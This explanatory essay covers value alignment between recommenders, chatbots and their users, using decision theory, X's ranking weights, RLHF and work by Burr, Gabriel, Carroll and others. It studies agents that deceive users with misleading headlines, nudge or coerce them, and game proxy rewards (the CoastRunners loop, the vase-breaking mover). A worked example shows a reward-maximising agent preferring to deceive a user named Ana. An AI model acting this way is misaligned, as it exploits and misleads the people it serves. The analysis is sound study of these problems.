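# Value Alignment Between an Intelligent Software Agent and Its Users When Their Utilities Diverge

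## What is an intelligent software agent, and how do its users reward it?

An intelligent software agent is a program that uses a model of its environment to choose actions toward a goal, and updates the model from the results. News recommenders, video apps, advertising systems, fitness trackers and chatbots are all examples. Their environment includes a person, and they choose what that person sees. The person's response, such as a click, a purchase or a thumbs-up, determines how well the program has done by its own measure. Value alignment in this setting is the question of whether an agent that succeeds by that measure also serves its user well.

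The definition comes from Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman's *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (2018), which adapts it from the account of learning agents in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. By calling these programs agents, Burr and colleagues mean only that the programs make decisions according to preferences, using some representation of the environment. The word does not imply consciousness or responsibility, and Burr and colleagues stay neutral on whether the programs are moral agents.

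The agent chooses an action, such as which video to recommend or which products to display, in what order and at what price. The user responds by choosing something or leaving. This response determines the agent's reward, the signal its designers built it to maximise. It also gives the agent evidence about what the user knows and likes, which the agent uses to choose its next action. However, the agent observes responses only to what it shows. If it never recommends a documentary that the user would have loved, it has no record of that preference.

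### Expected utility

Burr and colleagues describe both parties with the standard tools of decision theory. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is for a given party. Probabilities express what the party believes will happen: P(s′ | a, s) is the probability that action a, taken in situation s, leads to situation s′. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

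EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × U(a, s′), summed over every possible s′

An ideal agent works this out for every available action and takes the one with the highest result.

Suppose a news app has one free slot and its agent must choose between a report on a transport strike and a story about a celebrity quarrel. The reader will ignore the story, open it, or open it and share it, and the app's designers have set the agent's utility for these outcomes at 0, 1 and 3. From past data, the agent estimates their probabilities at 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 for the strike report, and 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02 for the quarrel story. The strike report has an expected utility of 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.30, and the quarrel story has 0.28 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 0.34, so the agent shows the quarrel story. If the designers raise the utility of a share to 5, the expected utility of the strike report rises to 0.40 and that of the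 quarrel story to only 0.38, so the agent shows the strike report instead.

Somebody changed a number between the two calculations, but the reader and the agent's beliefs about the reader stayed the same. Neither sum includes the reader's own utility; the reader affects them only through the probabilities.

No human or program carries out such calculations in full. Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which Burr and colleagues adopt, is that real decision-makers have incomplete information, limited memory and limited time to compute, and often do not know all their options, so they use shortcuts. A person choosing from a million videos picks something near the top of the list, or goes by the picture or by what other people seem to like. Many software agents that learn take a different kind of shortcut, keeping a running estimate of the reward each action tends to bring instead of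 working through the outcomes.

Recommenders are useful because no user could examine the whole catalogue unaided. But users' limits also lead them to take shortcuts, and anyone who knows a person's shortcuts can use them to steer that person. They can learn how to do this by experiment, without a theory of psychology. Google once chose the colour of its links by trying 41 shades of blue on samples of users, a method known as A/B testing, and a learning agent can run such trials continuously.

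### From clicks to a ranking

A recommender's core is a model that predicts what a user will do with an item. It is trained on logs that record the user, the item, the time of day, and whether the user clicked. In one common design, the model represents each user and each item as a list of numbers and combines the two lists into a single value. Training adjusts the lists until this value is high where the logs show a click and low where they do not. A final step converts the value into a probability. A prediction of 0.08 means that about eight in a hundred comparable showings should end in a click. Users with similar histories end up with similar lists, so the system can offer one person what similar people clicked, even without a description of what the item contains.

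In August 2026 the social network X published the code behind its "For You" feed, which shows unusually clearly what happens to such predictions. In *Auf GitHub*, Pensler quotes Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, who described the release as the central code that retrieves posts and arranges them for a particular user. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the code, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, selects 50 and shows 35. A model predicts about sixty things for each candidate, including the chance that this user will like the post, reply to it, copy its link or report it. The system multiplies each prediction by a set weight and adds up the results. The table applies four of the August weights to one post, using probabilities invented for illustration.

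| Predicted action | Weight | Probability | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.25% | 0.050 |
| Report the post | −234 | 0.02% | −0.047 |

This is the expected-utility formula applied in a commercial product. A user can both like a post and reply to it, so the contributions are added together. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the release, gives the same fortyfold ratio between a copied link and a like. The weights multiply the predicted probability that this viewer will act, and the formula does not count likes or reports that a post has already received. The widely repeated claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) is therefore a misreading. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight to affect the ranking. Further rules then adjust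 the sum. For instance, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account that the user does not follow keeps 75%.

Much of what such a system learns comes from implicit feedback, which is behaviour that the agent treats as evidence of preference although the user did not offer it as a rating. Seconds spent on a post are implicit feedback, whereas a five-star review is explicit. Operators like implicit feedback because it is plentiful and requires no effort from the user, but it does not show why the user acted. A reply may express delight or fury, and Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study which found that X's ranking treats outrage as interest. Such feedback, like a click, is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about.

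Prediction alone gives poor guidance on items that few people have seen. A bandit algorithm, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts, addresses this by using some of its choices to learn about such items. A simple version shows the item with the best estimated click rate 95% of the time and a random item otherwise, while better versions favour items whose click rate is still uncertain. X's August code included an optional bandit of the second type, off by default, for little-seen posts from small accounts. A bandit evaluates each choice separately, whereas a reinforcement learner adds up rewards over a whole sequence of choices, as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose one video has a 10% chance of a click and another has an 8% chance, but the second also makes the user 5 percentage points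 more likely to click on tomorrow's recommendation. A bandit that has learned the click rates shows the first. A reinforcement learner with γ = 0.9 also counts the effect on tomorrow's click, which adds 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 to the second video's value for a total of 0.125, so it shows the second.

### Training a chatbot on human ratings

After its first stage of training, a language model can continue text but has no particular tendency to answer questions well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one of the main ways to turn it into a chatbot. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give answers scores that fit the raters' choices. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. This probability is 50% when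 the scores are equal and about 73% when A scores one point higher. Finally, the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, typically with a penalty for changing too much from the original model.

A chatbot goes through the same cycle as a news feed, but more slowly, because its parameters usually stay fixed during a conversation and change between versions. The raters are often paid contractors instead of users, though developers can also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give. The reward comes from a model that predicts what a rater would approve, so an answer that helps no one can still earn a high reward, either because the prediction is wrong or because a rater would approve the answer anyway. Developers also train chatbots on tasks with checkable answers, such as code that must pass a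 test, where the reward doesn't depend on approval.

### User, agent and operator

Usually the operator, meaning the company or institution that deploys the agent, chooses the objective, and the users and raters do not. Burr and colleagues point out that a designer selects an artificial agent's utility function and keeps it fixed, while the agent's beliefs can change with experience. More data therefore helps the agent predict its users better but doesn't change the objective those predictions serve.

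X's weights show how much discretion this leaves. In the August 2026 code, a predicted reply had a weight of 5, which the company had raised to 20 for original posts where author and reader follow each other. By December the weight of a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who goes through each release. The company also set the weights in its earlier system. In the code it published in 2023, when it was called Twitter, a like had half the weight of a repost and a reply had 27 times the weight of a repost, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. A reply therefore outweighed a like 54 to 1 in 2023, compared with 10 to 1 in August 2026, though the two ratios are not strictly comparable because the underlying prediction models differ.

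The operator's interests also differ from the agent's reward. A newspaper wants subscribers, income and a good reputation. If it sets its recommender to maximise clicks, the recommender may fill the front page with misleading headlines that raise the click count but drive subscribers away, which serves neither the reader nor the newspaper. Some services also have more than one kind of user. A ride-hailing app, for example, matches drivers with passengers, who want different things from the same trip.

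### Agents built as assistants

An agent can learn from a user's actions without profiting from them, as the first generation of such programs did. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes two prototypes built at the MIT Media Laboratory, a mail clerk and a calendar manager, both modeled on a personal assistant. The mail clerk recorded what the user did with each message, along with features of the situation such as sender and subject. When a new message arrived, the agent looked up the most similar past cases, predicted the user's action and computed its confidence in the prediction. It made a suggestion if its confidence was above one threshold, and if its confidence was above a second, higher threshold, it acted without asking and kept a record that the user could inspect. The user set both thresholds separately for each type of action, and could require more confidence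 for actions that were hard to undo. Seven calendar agents were tested on several months' worth of simulated meeting problems. All seven came to predict mostly correctly, and almost all of their mistakes were predictions made with low confidence.

These agents also relied on implicit feedback, and counted it against a suggestion if the user ignored it and did something else. A prediction was right if it matched what the user would have done anyway, so the calendar agent gained nothing when its user held more meetings, whereas a recommender rewarded per click gains when its user clicks more. Both learn from behaviour, but their designers chose different standards of success.

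The assistants were meant to help their users, but they did not do it well. *Interface agents*, Middleton's survey of the field, lists extracting users' goals from observation and feedback as an open problem, and reports that users of one commercial product, Open Sesame!, followed 2 of its 129 suggestions. Critics at the time worried mainly about control. *How Might People Interact with Agents* (Norman, 1997) argues that people would accept agents only if they could find out what an agent had done for them, trace the steps and undo them. The essay also describes an agent that works for somebody else, an intruder that arrives by e-mail, searches the recipient's records and reports back to the sender.

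## What does it mean for an agent's objective to be aligned with a user's?

Researchers have defined alignment in several ways that sound alike but classify the same program differently. The simplest definition is that an agent is aligned with a user if it has the user's utility function. Taken literally, this could make the agent useless to the user. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that observes a person's morning behaviour and correctly infers that the person wants coffee. If the robot copied that desire, it would want coffee for itself. The problem disappears if the utility function describes outcomes from a third-person view, since Ana and her robot can then rank "Ana has coffee" equally high.

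Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead ask that an agent's actions "contribute to the maximization of value for the humans". This is a condition on results, so an outsider can check it without knowing how the program works. But it also makes alignment depend on circumstances. A recommender that maximises clicks meets the condition in a week when the most clickable stories are also the most useful, and fails it the next week when they no longer are, even though its code hasn't changed. The formal model in the same paper, the assistance game, removes this dependence by making the agent's payoff the user's utility, which the agent has to learn.

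Other definitions refer to the user's intentions. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called a system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what people want it to do. An assistant that misunderstands a request and books the wrong restaurant is still aligned in this sense. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) instead requires the agent's behaviour to match the user's intentions, so the wrong booking would be a failure of alignment.

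Christiano's definition separates bad aims from bad information, which need different fixes. But it classes some serious harms as mere incompetence, such as when an agent sincerely trying to help talks its user into worse values. It is also hard to say what a program is trying to do. X's ranking formula is a weighted sum that engineers wrote down, so its aim is on record. A chatbot's training objective is on record too, but training may produce tendencies that differ from the objective, much as natural selection favoured reproduction and produced people who use contraception. For an agent with a known numerical reward, a definition based on results has another advantage, which is that one can calculate how badly the agent fails to meet it.

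### The alignment gap

Let V(a) be the user's expected utility when the agent takes action a, and R(a) the agent's expected reward. Let a* be the action with the highest R. The alignment gap is then

Gap = max V(a) − V(a*)

where the maximum runs over every action open to the agent. The gap is never negative, and it is zero when the agent's choice is as good for the user as any other. Both V and R use the true probabilities, so the gap leaves out whatever the user loses through the agent's bad predictions.

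Suppose an agent can show a user one of three articles, and earns 1 if the user clicks on it and 0 otherwise. An article the user ignores is worth 0 to the user.

| Article | Chance of a click (agent's expected reward) | Worth to a user who clicks | User's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Third | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The agent shows the third article, which gives the user an expected utility of −0.5. The first article would have given 2.0, so the gap is 2.5.

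Here the user would have been better off with an empty slot, but a gap can exist even when the agent's choice benefits the user. If the third article were worth +1 to a user who clicked, the agent would still show it, and the user would gain 0.5 on average, leaving a gap of 1.5. People can therefore be glad of a service that is much less useful to them than it could be.

### Trading without a shared goal

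Burr and colleagues call it trading when an agent offers options that it expects to benefit both itself and the user. The agent keeps a model of the user's utility but "does not adopt that model as its own". For instance, a news site designed to attract traffic may offer the articles its readers value most because readers will open them. Such an agent does not share the user's utility function and is not trying to do what the user wants, but it may still serve the user well.

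Suppose that honest headlines let users see in advance what each of the three articles is worth to them. Nobody clicks on the third, so the agent shows the second. The user's expected gain is now 1.8, and the gap shrinks from 2.5 to 0.2, even though the agent is still rewarded only for clicks. If the agent's reward were a tenth of the user's gain or loss, its expected rewards for the three articles would be 0.20, 0.18 and −0.05, so it would show the first and remove the remaining gap.

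This arrangement depends on the user being able to judge an option before choosing it. If the headlines become misleading, the third article comes back. It also depends on the agent's gain from each option roughly matching the option's value to the user. Burr and colleagues describe a video site that must choose between a free video and one that requires payment, when different videos also bring in different advertising revenue. The site may then earn more from the video that suits the user less. The user's ability to leave limits how far the site can favor that video.

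### How much agreement is enough?

Two utility functions can agree almost everywhere and still produce a large gap. For example, an agent might choose one article to show from a catalogue of 1,000, all certain to be read if shown. For 999 of them, the agent's reward equals the user's utility, with values from 0.01 to 9.99. The last article is worth −5 to the user and 10 to the agent. The user and the agent rank only 999 of the 499,500 pairs of articles differently, or 0.2%. But the agent shows the last article because it has the highest reward, and the gap between the user's utility for the best article and for the one shown is 9.99 + 5 = 14.99.

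Conversely, if the agent and the user both rank the same article first but rank the other 999 in opposite orders, they disagree on 99.8% of pairs, yet the gap is zero.

Average agreement is thus a poor guide, because the agent picks the article with the highest reward rather than drawing one at random. Each article added to the catalogue raises the chance that one scores highly for a reason the user does not share. The damage is smaller when the agent fills many slots, since a bad post in X's feed spoils only one of 35. Gabriel (2020) notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that a proxy can be almost right and still have an optimum that is disastrous by the true objective. Leike and colleagues give the example of BLEU, a measure of translation quality that produces degenerate translations when a system optimises it directly.

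Some differences between the agent's and the user's utility functions do not affect which action the agent chooses. If the agent's reward is always three times the user's utility plus seven, each action's expected reward is also three times the user's expected utility plus seven, so the ranking of actions stays the same. The same is true for any positive multiplier and any added constant.

However, rescaling the user's own numbers changes the size of the gap. Doubling every worth in the table raises the gap from 2.5 to 5, although the user is no better or worse off. A gap of 5 for one reader and 2.5 for another therefore does not show that the first is worse served, unless there is a reason to put both readers' numbers on a common scale.

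Uneven stretching can also cause harm. Suppose the agent scores a click on the three articles at 3.16, 2.45 and −1, using the square roots of the user's two positive values. It still ranks every outcome as the user does, but its expected rewards are now 0.63, 0.73 and −0.50, so it shows the second article and leaves a gap of 0.2. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent must match how much better the user considers one outcome than another, as well as the order.

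### What counts as the user's utility?

The gap depends entirely on the values of 10, 6 and −1, which were given. If they were instead inferred from behaviour, on the assumption that people choose what they want, the third article would rank highest because users click on it most often, and the gap would disappear by definition. Gabriel examines six candidates for what an agent should align with, mostly for the case of one person and one agent.

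A user's instructions are the easiest thing for an agent to observe, but following them literally can produce bad results. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program trained to maximise its score went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An agent that follows the user's intentions would avoid such literal readings, though it would need a good grasp of language and culture. But intentions can be misinformed or malicious, and a fast agent will face choices the user has formed no intention about. Someone who opens a news feed, for example, often intends little more than to see what is there.

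Revealed preferences have the advantage that the data already exist, but Gabriel raises several objections to relying on them. Preferences are hard to infer from behaviour, because any pattern of behaviour is optimal under many reward functions, and everyday behaviour gives little information about rare situations such as emergencies. People also choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or discounting the future too steeply, and they have preferences about how others should live. As the economist Amartya Sen observed, people who have had hard lives may also reconcile themselves to having little, so an agent that served their preferences faithfully would give them less than it gave people who expected more.

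A user's informed preferences are what they would want if they were rational and knew the facts. These preferences exclude simple errors, since a reader who knew that the third article was padding would not want it. But nobody can observe them directly, so someone has to decide how to correct the preferences that people do show. Gabriel, following David Hume, adds that a rational and informed person can still have self-destructive aims. An agent could instead promote the user's interests, meaning what is good for them, such as health, security, education, friendship and autonomy. Gabriel thinks that people disagree relatively little about the core of this list. An agent guided by it would not assist in self-harm, but it might assist in theft, which can be in a person's interest.

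For this reason Gabriel prefers alignment with values, under which the agent does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) finds this too vague to build from, and proposes defining values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding criteria that are merely means to something else. If values include moral ones, a good agent will sometimes have reasons to accept an alignment gap, since the gap measures how well it serves one user. For example, an agent that refuses to help its user steal leaves a gap when measured by the user's interests, but most people would want it to refuse.

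*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, but technical practice has been slower to change. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on value alignment, found that most did not define values and used "preferences" as a stand-in.

### Are preferences the wrong target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that aligning an agent with a person means satisfying that person's preferences, revealed or otherwise. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, often when a choice comes up, and that a ranking of options leaves the reasons out. Preferences are also incomplete. Someone deciding between two careers may find neither one better and yet not regard them as equally good, and no single utility function can represent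 such a person's preferences. The "best expected utility" in the definition of the gap is then undefined.

Preferences also change as people learn, drift, take up new ways of life, and adapt to their conditions, including oppressive or addictive ones. It is unclear whether an agent should serve the earlier person or the later one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) frames the same difficulty in terms of influence, arguing that judging systems by whether they satisfy expressed preferences does not separate a system that respects people from one that shapes what they come to want.

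As an alternative, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an agent should meet the norms of its role. A good assistant, for instance, acknowledges that it is unsure what the person wants, does not pretend to know the answer to a hard choice, lets the person's values change without manipulating them, and may refuse to harm others. They argue that chatbot training already works partly this way. Raters who mark an answer as helpful or truthful are judging how good it is as an answer, and are usually not reporting what they would want for themselves.

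Defenders of preferences reply that an agent could aim at informed preferences, which would cover changes that come from learning, or use a utility function that gives weight to other people's utilities, which would cover a parent's concern for a child. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept both as partial solutions, but point out that no amount of information settles which preferences to serve when a person's values have really changed. Economists have also suggested excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction, and philosophers have suggested using "laundered" preferences, with the biases removed, or preferences about which preferences to have.

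Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) answer in *Full-Stack Alignment* that every such correction needs a judgement that preferences cannot supply, such as what counts as full information or which conditions disqualify a choice. This is a strong argument against treating preferences as the foundation, but a weaker one against using corrected preferences and making those judgements openly.

We can judge an agent misaligned even when the user's preferences are incomplete, provided they are definite enough to rule out what the agent does. Suppose the user can place the worth of the first article only somewhere between 4 and 10. Its expected utility then lies between 0.8 and 2.0, so we can't tell whether it is better than the second article, whose expected utility is 1.8. But the third article is still worse than either, and showing it leaves the user between 2.3 and 2.5 worse off than showing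 the better of the other two.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also concede that a single numerical reward can be adequate for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade quality against cost. A news recommender is hard to classify because choosing one article is a narrow task, but over ten years it may choose much of what a person reads. Their own proposal, that the people affected negotiate the norms for each role, also leaves a good deal open, since an assistant that follows such norms must still learn what its user prefers. Edelman and colleagues describe the richer models of value that they favour as still mostly theoretical. In practice, both camps need evidence about preferences, but they disagree about whether satisfying those preferences is the final test of alignment.

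### Reward functions as contracts

Employers have long faced a version of this problem, which economists call the principal–agent problem. A principal, such as a shop owner, delegates work to an agent, such as a manager, whose interests differ. The ideal remedy would be a complete contract that fixed the agent's pay for every action in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function to such a contract and argues that it will be incomplete for similar reasons. Designers, like lawyers, cannot foresee everything, and covering more cases costs money. Engineers cannot reward a quality that no known method can teach a program to recognise, just as courts cannot enforce a term that nobody can verify. Designers and lawyers may also leave gaps on purpose and revise the terms later, as X does when it changes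 the weights in its ranking formula.

The comparison works best for jobs where only some of the work can be measured. A school that pays teachers by test results encourages them to drill for the test at the expense of creative problem-solving, and a garage that pays mechanics per completed repair encourages them to mislead customers about what needs repairing. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that it can be better to weaken the incentive for the measurable part, for example by paying teachers a fixed salary. A recommender rewarded per click is in the mechanic's position, because clicks are easier to count than whether readers came away better informed. On this analysis, an operator that cannot measure how much readers learned should consider rewarding clicks less, even though its click data are excellent.

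The comparison is less exact for motives, because a human employee arrives with their own desires, whereas a program has whatever objective its designers give it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that misalignment in AI comes entirely from missing information, because designers who could write down the correct reward function could program it in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield qualify this by arguing that once a program pursues a reward that differs from what people want, the two sides have a conflict of interest much like that between an employer and an employee.

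Courts, customs, reputation and conscience also add unwritten terms to human contracts, and a bare reward function has none. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward does not depend on the vase. A human mover on the same terms would walk around it. Language models have narrowed this difference in one respect, since human writing gives them ample evidence that movers should not break vases, but a formula that adds up predicted clicks and replies contains no such information.

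The most important difference is that users are not the principal. The claim that misalignment comes only from missing information assumes that the designer would install the user's utility function if it were available. Burr and colleagues note that many operators earn their money from advertising and benefit from heavy traffic, so they may have reason not to install it. Even a willing designer could not give a ride-hailing app a single user utility function, because its driver and passenger want different prices.

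Economists' simplest solution for a badly motivated manager is to sell the manager the firm, so that the manager keeps its profits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the equivalent for Facebook's news feed would be to give the algorithm the broad set of values that users, advertisers and others care about. But if the algorithm's reward is the firm's profit, as the manager's is, it becomes aligned with the owner. The difference between 2.0 and −0.5 for the reader then affects its choices only if it affects the company's income, and only by that much.

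## How can an agent profit from a user's action without serving the user?

An agent that is rewarded when its user acts can either offer something the user will be glad to have chosen or change how the user chooses. Burr and colleagues sort the available methods by which part of the user's decision each affects.

Coercion removes some of the user's possible actions or attaches conditions to them. Deception gives the user a false estimate of how good an action would be, so the user reasons correctly from false premises. Trading offers options that benefit both sides. Nudging uses the mental shortcuts people rely on to choose, without changing the options or their payoffs. Burr and colleagues classify both trading and nudging as persuasion, their term for any influence without coercion or deception.

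| Method | Recommender | Chatbot or shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A video site plays a film only after an advertisement that the viewer cannot skip | A support chatbot will not cancel a subscription until the customer has answered three offers |
| Deception | A headline promises news that the article does not contain | A booking agent claims that one room is left when there are twenty |
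| Trading | A music shop suggests an album that the listener will enjoy, and earns money when the listener buys it | A hotel agent asks whether price or location matters more, finds a suitable room and earns a commission |
| Nudging | A video app starts the next episode unless the viewer stops it | A shopping agent lists its own brand first, because many people take the first item |

All four methods affect a single choice and otherwise leave the user's beliefs and utility unchanged, whereas repeated use may have lasting effects on them.

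Suppose Ana opens a video app. A film would be worth 6 to her, a game show 2, and closing the app 3. The agent earns 1 if she watches the film, 8 if she watches the game show, and nothing if she leaves. Left to herself, she watches the film. If the agent withdrew the film, she would leave, since 3 is more than 2. But the agent can make her sit through an advertisement before the film, and she will put up with this as long as it reduces the film's value to her by less than 3.

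The agent has several ways to get her to watch the game show:

- **Deception:** It labels the game show as a film that she would value at 7. She watches it and gets 2, and the agent earns 8.
- **Trading:** It adds a voucher that is worth 5 to her and costs the operator 5. She gets 7 and the agent earns 3, so both do better than with the film.
- **Nudging:** It starts the game show automatically. If she lets it run six times out of ten and otherwise switches to the film, the agent earns 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2 on average, and she gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.6.

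The agent gains most from deceiving Ana, less from nudging her and least from trading with her, while Ana would rank the three in the opposite order. An agent that maximises this reward will deceive her unless its designers have ruled that out or the reward also reflects what the operator loses when she stops trusting the app. Even in the trade, an agent that knew her values could leave her barely better off than with the film, because any voucher worth more than 4 would make her switch.

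An agent that tests headlines on its users can deceive them without having a concept of deception, because it will keep any misleading headline that attracts more clicks.

### Borderline cases

Burr and colleagues count an unskippable advertisement as a mild form of coercion, because the viewer has no other way to reach the content. The operator could reply that this is a trade, because the advertisement pays for the film and anyone may leave. The two sides are making different comparisons, since Ana is worse off than if the film came without the advertisement but better off than if the app offered no film.

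Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) define coercion more strictly in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, where it means leaving a person only one acceptable choice. Under this definition, the advertisement is coercive only if leaving is not an acceptable choice.

The same question arises when a service requires people to consent to data collection before they can use it. Burr and colleagues describe a German antitrust case against Facebook, in which regulators considered whether the company was exploiting people's fear of social isolation or merely setting terms that they were free to reject. If closing the app were worth 0 to Ana instead of 3, the agent could impose conditions that reduced her utility by almost 6 before she left. A demand for consent may therefore be fair on a small site but coercive on a network that all of a person's friends use.

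Defaults are the standard example of a nudge. Amazon, for instance, has favoured the Kindle edition of a book over the paperback. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term, require that a nudge take little effort or money to avoid. A preselected edition meets this requirement if one click changes it, but a subscription that takes an afternoon to cancel does not. They also point out that a choice has to be presented in some way, so it is more useful to know how the operator picked a default than to know that one exists. A shop that preselects the edition most buyers prefer saves them a click, while one that preselects the edition with the highest margin exploits their inertia.

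A true but emotive headline is usually a nudge too. Burr and colleagues describe an agent that uses emotional associations to attract clicks to an inferior item. They do not count this as deception because the agent does not misrepresent the options. But true statements can still mislead. Carroll and colleagues imagine someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes.

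In Burr and colleagues' model, a headline therefore deceives users if it gives them a false estimate of the payoff, even if every word is accurate. Suppose a headline about a patient's death leads readers to expect evidence that a hospital is dangerous, but the article describes a one-in-a-million complication. The headline has deceived them. It would merely have nudged them if the article had contained the evidence they expected.

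### When does influence become manipulation?

Many people would call the worse cases manipulation, which is not one of the four categories. Carroll and colleagues examine how the term could apply to AI systems whose designers did not intend to manipulate anyone. They find that definitions differ over four things:

- **Incentive:** Does influencing the person increase the reward that the system receives in training?
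- **Intent:** Can we understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect its objective? This does not require consciousness. One proposal asks whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, predicted that its action would cause it, and benefited from it.
- **Covertness:** How far is the person unaware of the way in which the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences?
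- **Harm:** Is the person worse off than they would have been without the influence?

Carroll and colleagues do not combine these into a single definition of manipulation, though they think covertness is probably necessary. On their account, a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they do not. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because manipulation does not have to create false beliefs.

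The two schemes often agree. Under both, the compulsory advertisement is too obvious to be manipulation, and the false claim about the last hotel room is deception. They disagree about clickbait that an agent has learned by trial and error. Burr and colleagues classify it as deception because of its effect on the reader. Carroll and colleagues note that definitions of deception generally require an intention to cause a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. A ranking system that predicts only clicks may meet all four conditions for intending the click. But it does not predict what readers will believe, so by that standard it does not intend to deceive them, even though they are just as misled.

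This makes intent a poor basis for protecting users from simple recommenders, though it is more useful for a chatbot that can plan a conversation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) defends the intent criterion because it separates systematic manipulation from accidents, such as when an agent trying items at random shows a misleading headline once.

Harm is also hard to identify because some programs are supposed to change what their users believe, such as a tutoring program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises. Some researchers avoid deciding which changes are bad by classing all intentional influence as manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues object that this would count the tutoring program as manipulative even when a student has asked for its help.

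Telling people about an agent's covert influence is not enough to cancel it. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports experiments with political advertisements that did or did not match a participant's openness to experience, a personality trait. The matched advertisements kept an advantage even when people had been warned. A notice that an advertisement is personalised therefore does not turn a nudge into a trade. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) allows for this by using a definition of manipulation that centres on exploiting vulnerabilities in people's judgement and treats covertness as common but not essential.

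### Advertisements matched to personality

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran the best-known field test of such steering, described in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. Their three advertising campaigns, mainly on Facebook, reached about 3.7 million people. They reported up to 40% more clicks in one campaign and up to 50% more purchases in another. Burr and colleagues cite these results as clear evidence that a readily available technique can control users' behaviour.

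Facebook let advertisers select people by the pages they had "liked", but not by personality. Matz and colleagues used a database that paired users' likes with their scores on a personality questionnaire to find which likes went with which traits. Liking the science-fiction series *Stargate*, for example, went with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" went with extraversion.

The largest campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women. Matz and colleagues wrote some advertisements for extraverts and others for introverts, and showed both kinds to each group. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy, but no more likely to click. There were 390 purchases among 3.1 million people, and matching raised purchases from about 10 to about 15 per 100,000 women reached.

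The 40% figure comes from a campaign for a crossword app that matched advertisements to people's openness to experience and reached 84,176 people. About 1.5% of people clicked on a matched advertisement and 1.1% on a mismatched one. The third campaign, for a puzzle game with a mostly introverted audience, compared the company's usual text with a calmer text written for introverts. The calmer text had 1.3 times the click rate and 1.15 times the installation rate.

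An effect that no individual would notice can still be valuable to an operator. The advertisements written for extraverts cost £15.93 per purchase when shown to the wrong audience and £8.32 when shown to the right one.

However, these comparisons may not measure the effect of matching. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, argue that the designs do not adequately control for other factors related to both the targeting and the outcome. The main problem is that Facebook, not the researchers, decided who within each audience saw which advertisement. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain that an advertising platform predicts who will respond to each advertisement and shows it to those people, even during a test. Two advertisements therefore reach different mixes of people, which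 can distort the result, and the advertiser cannot see how the mixes differ.

When a platform shows two advertisements to different audiences, the less effective one can sell to a larger share of its viewers. Suppose that advertisement A sells to 4% of keen shoppers and 1% of casual ones, while B sells to 3% and 0.5%, so A is better with both groups. If the platform shows A to an audience that is 20% keen and B to one that is 80% keen, A sells to 1.6% of its viewers and B to 2.5%.

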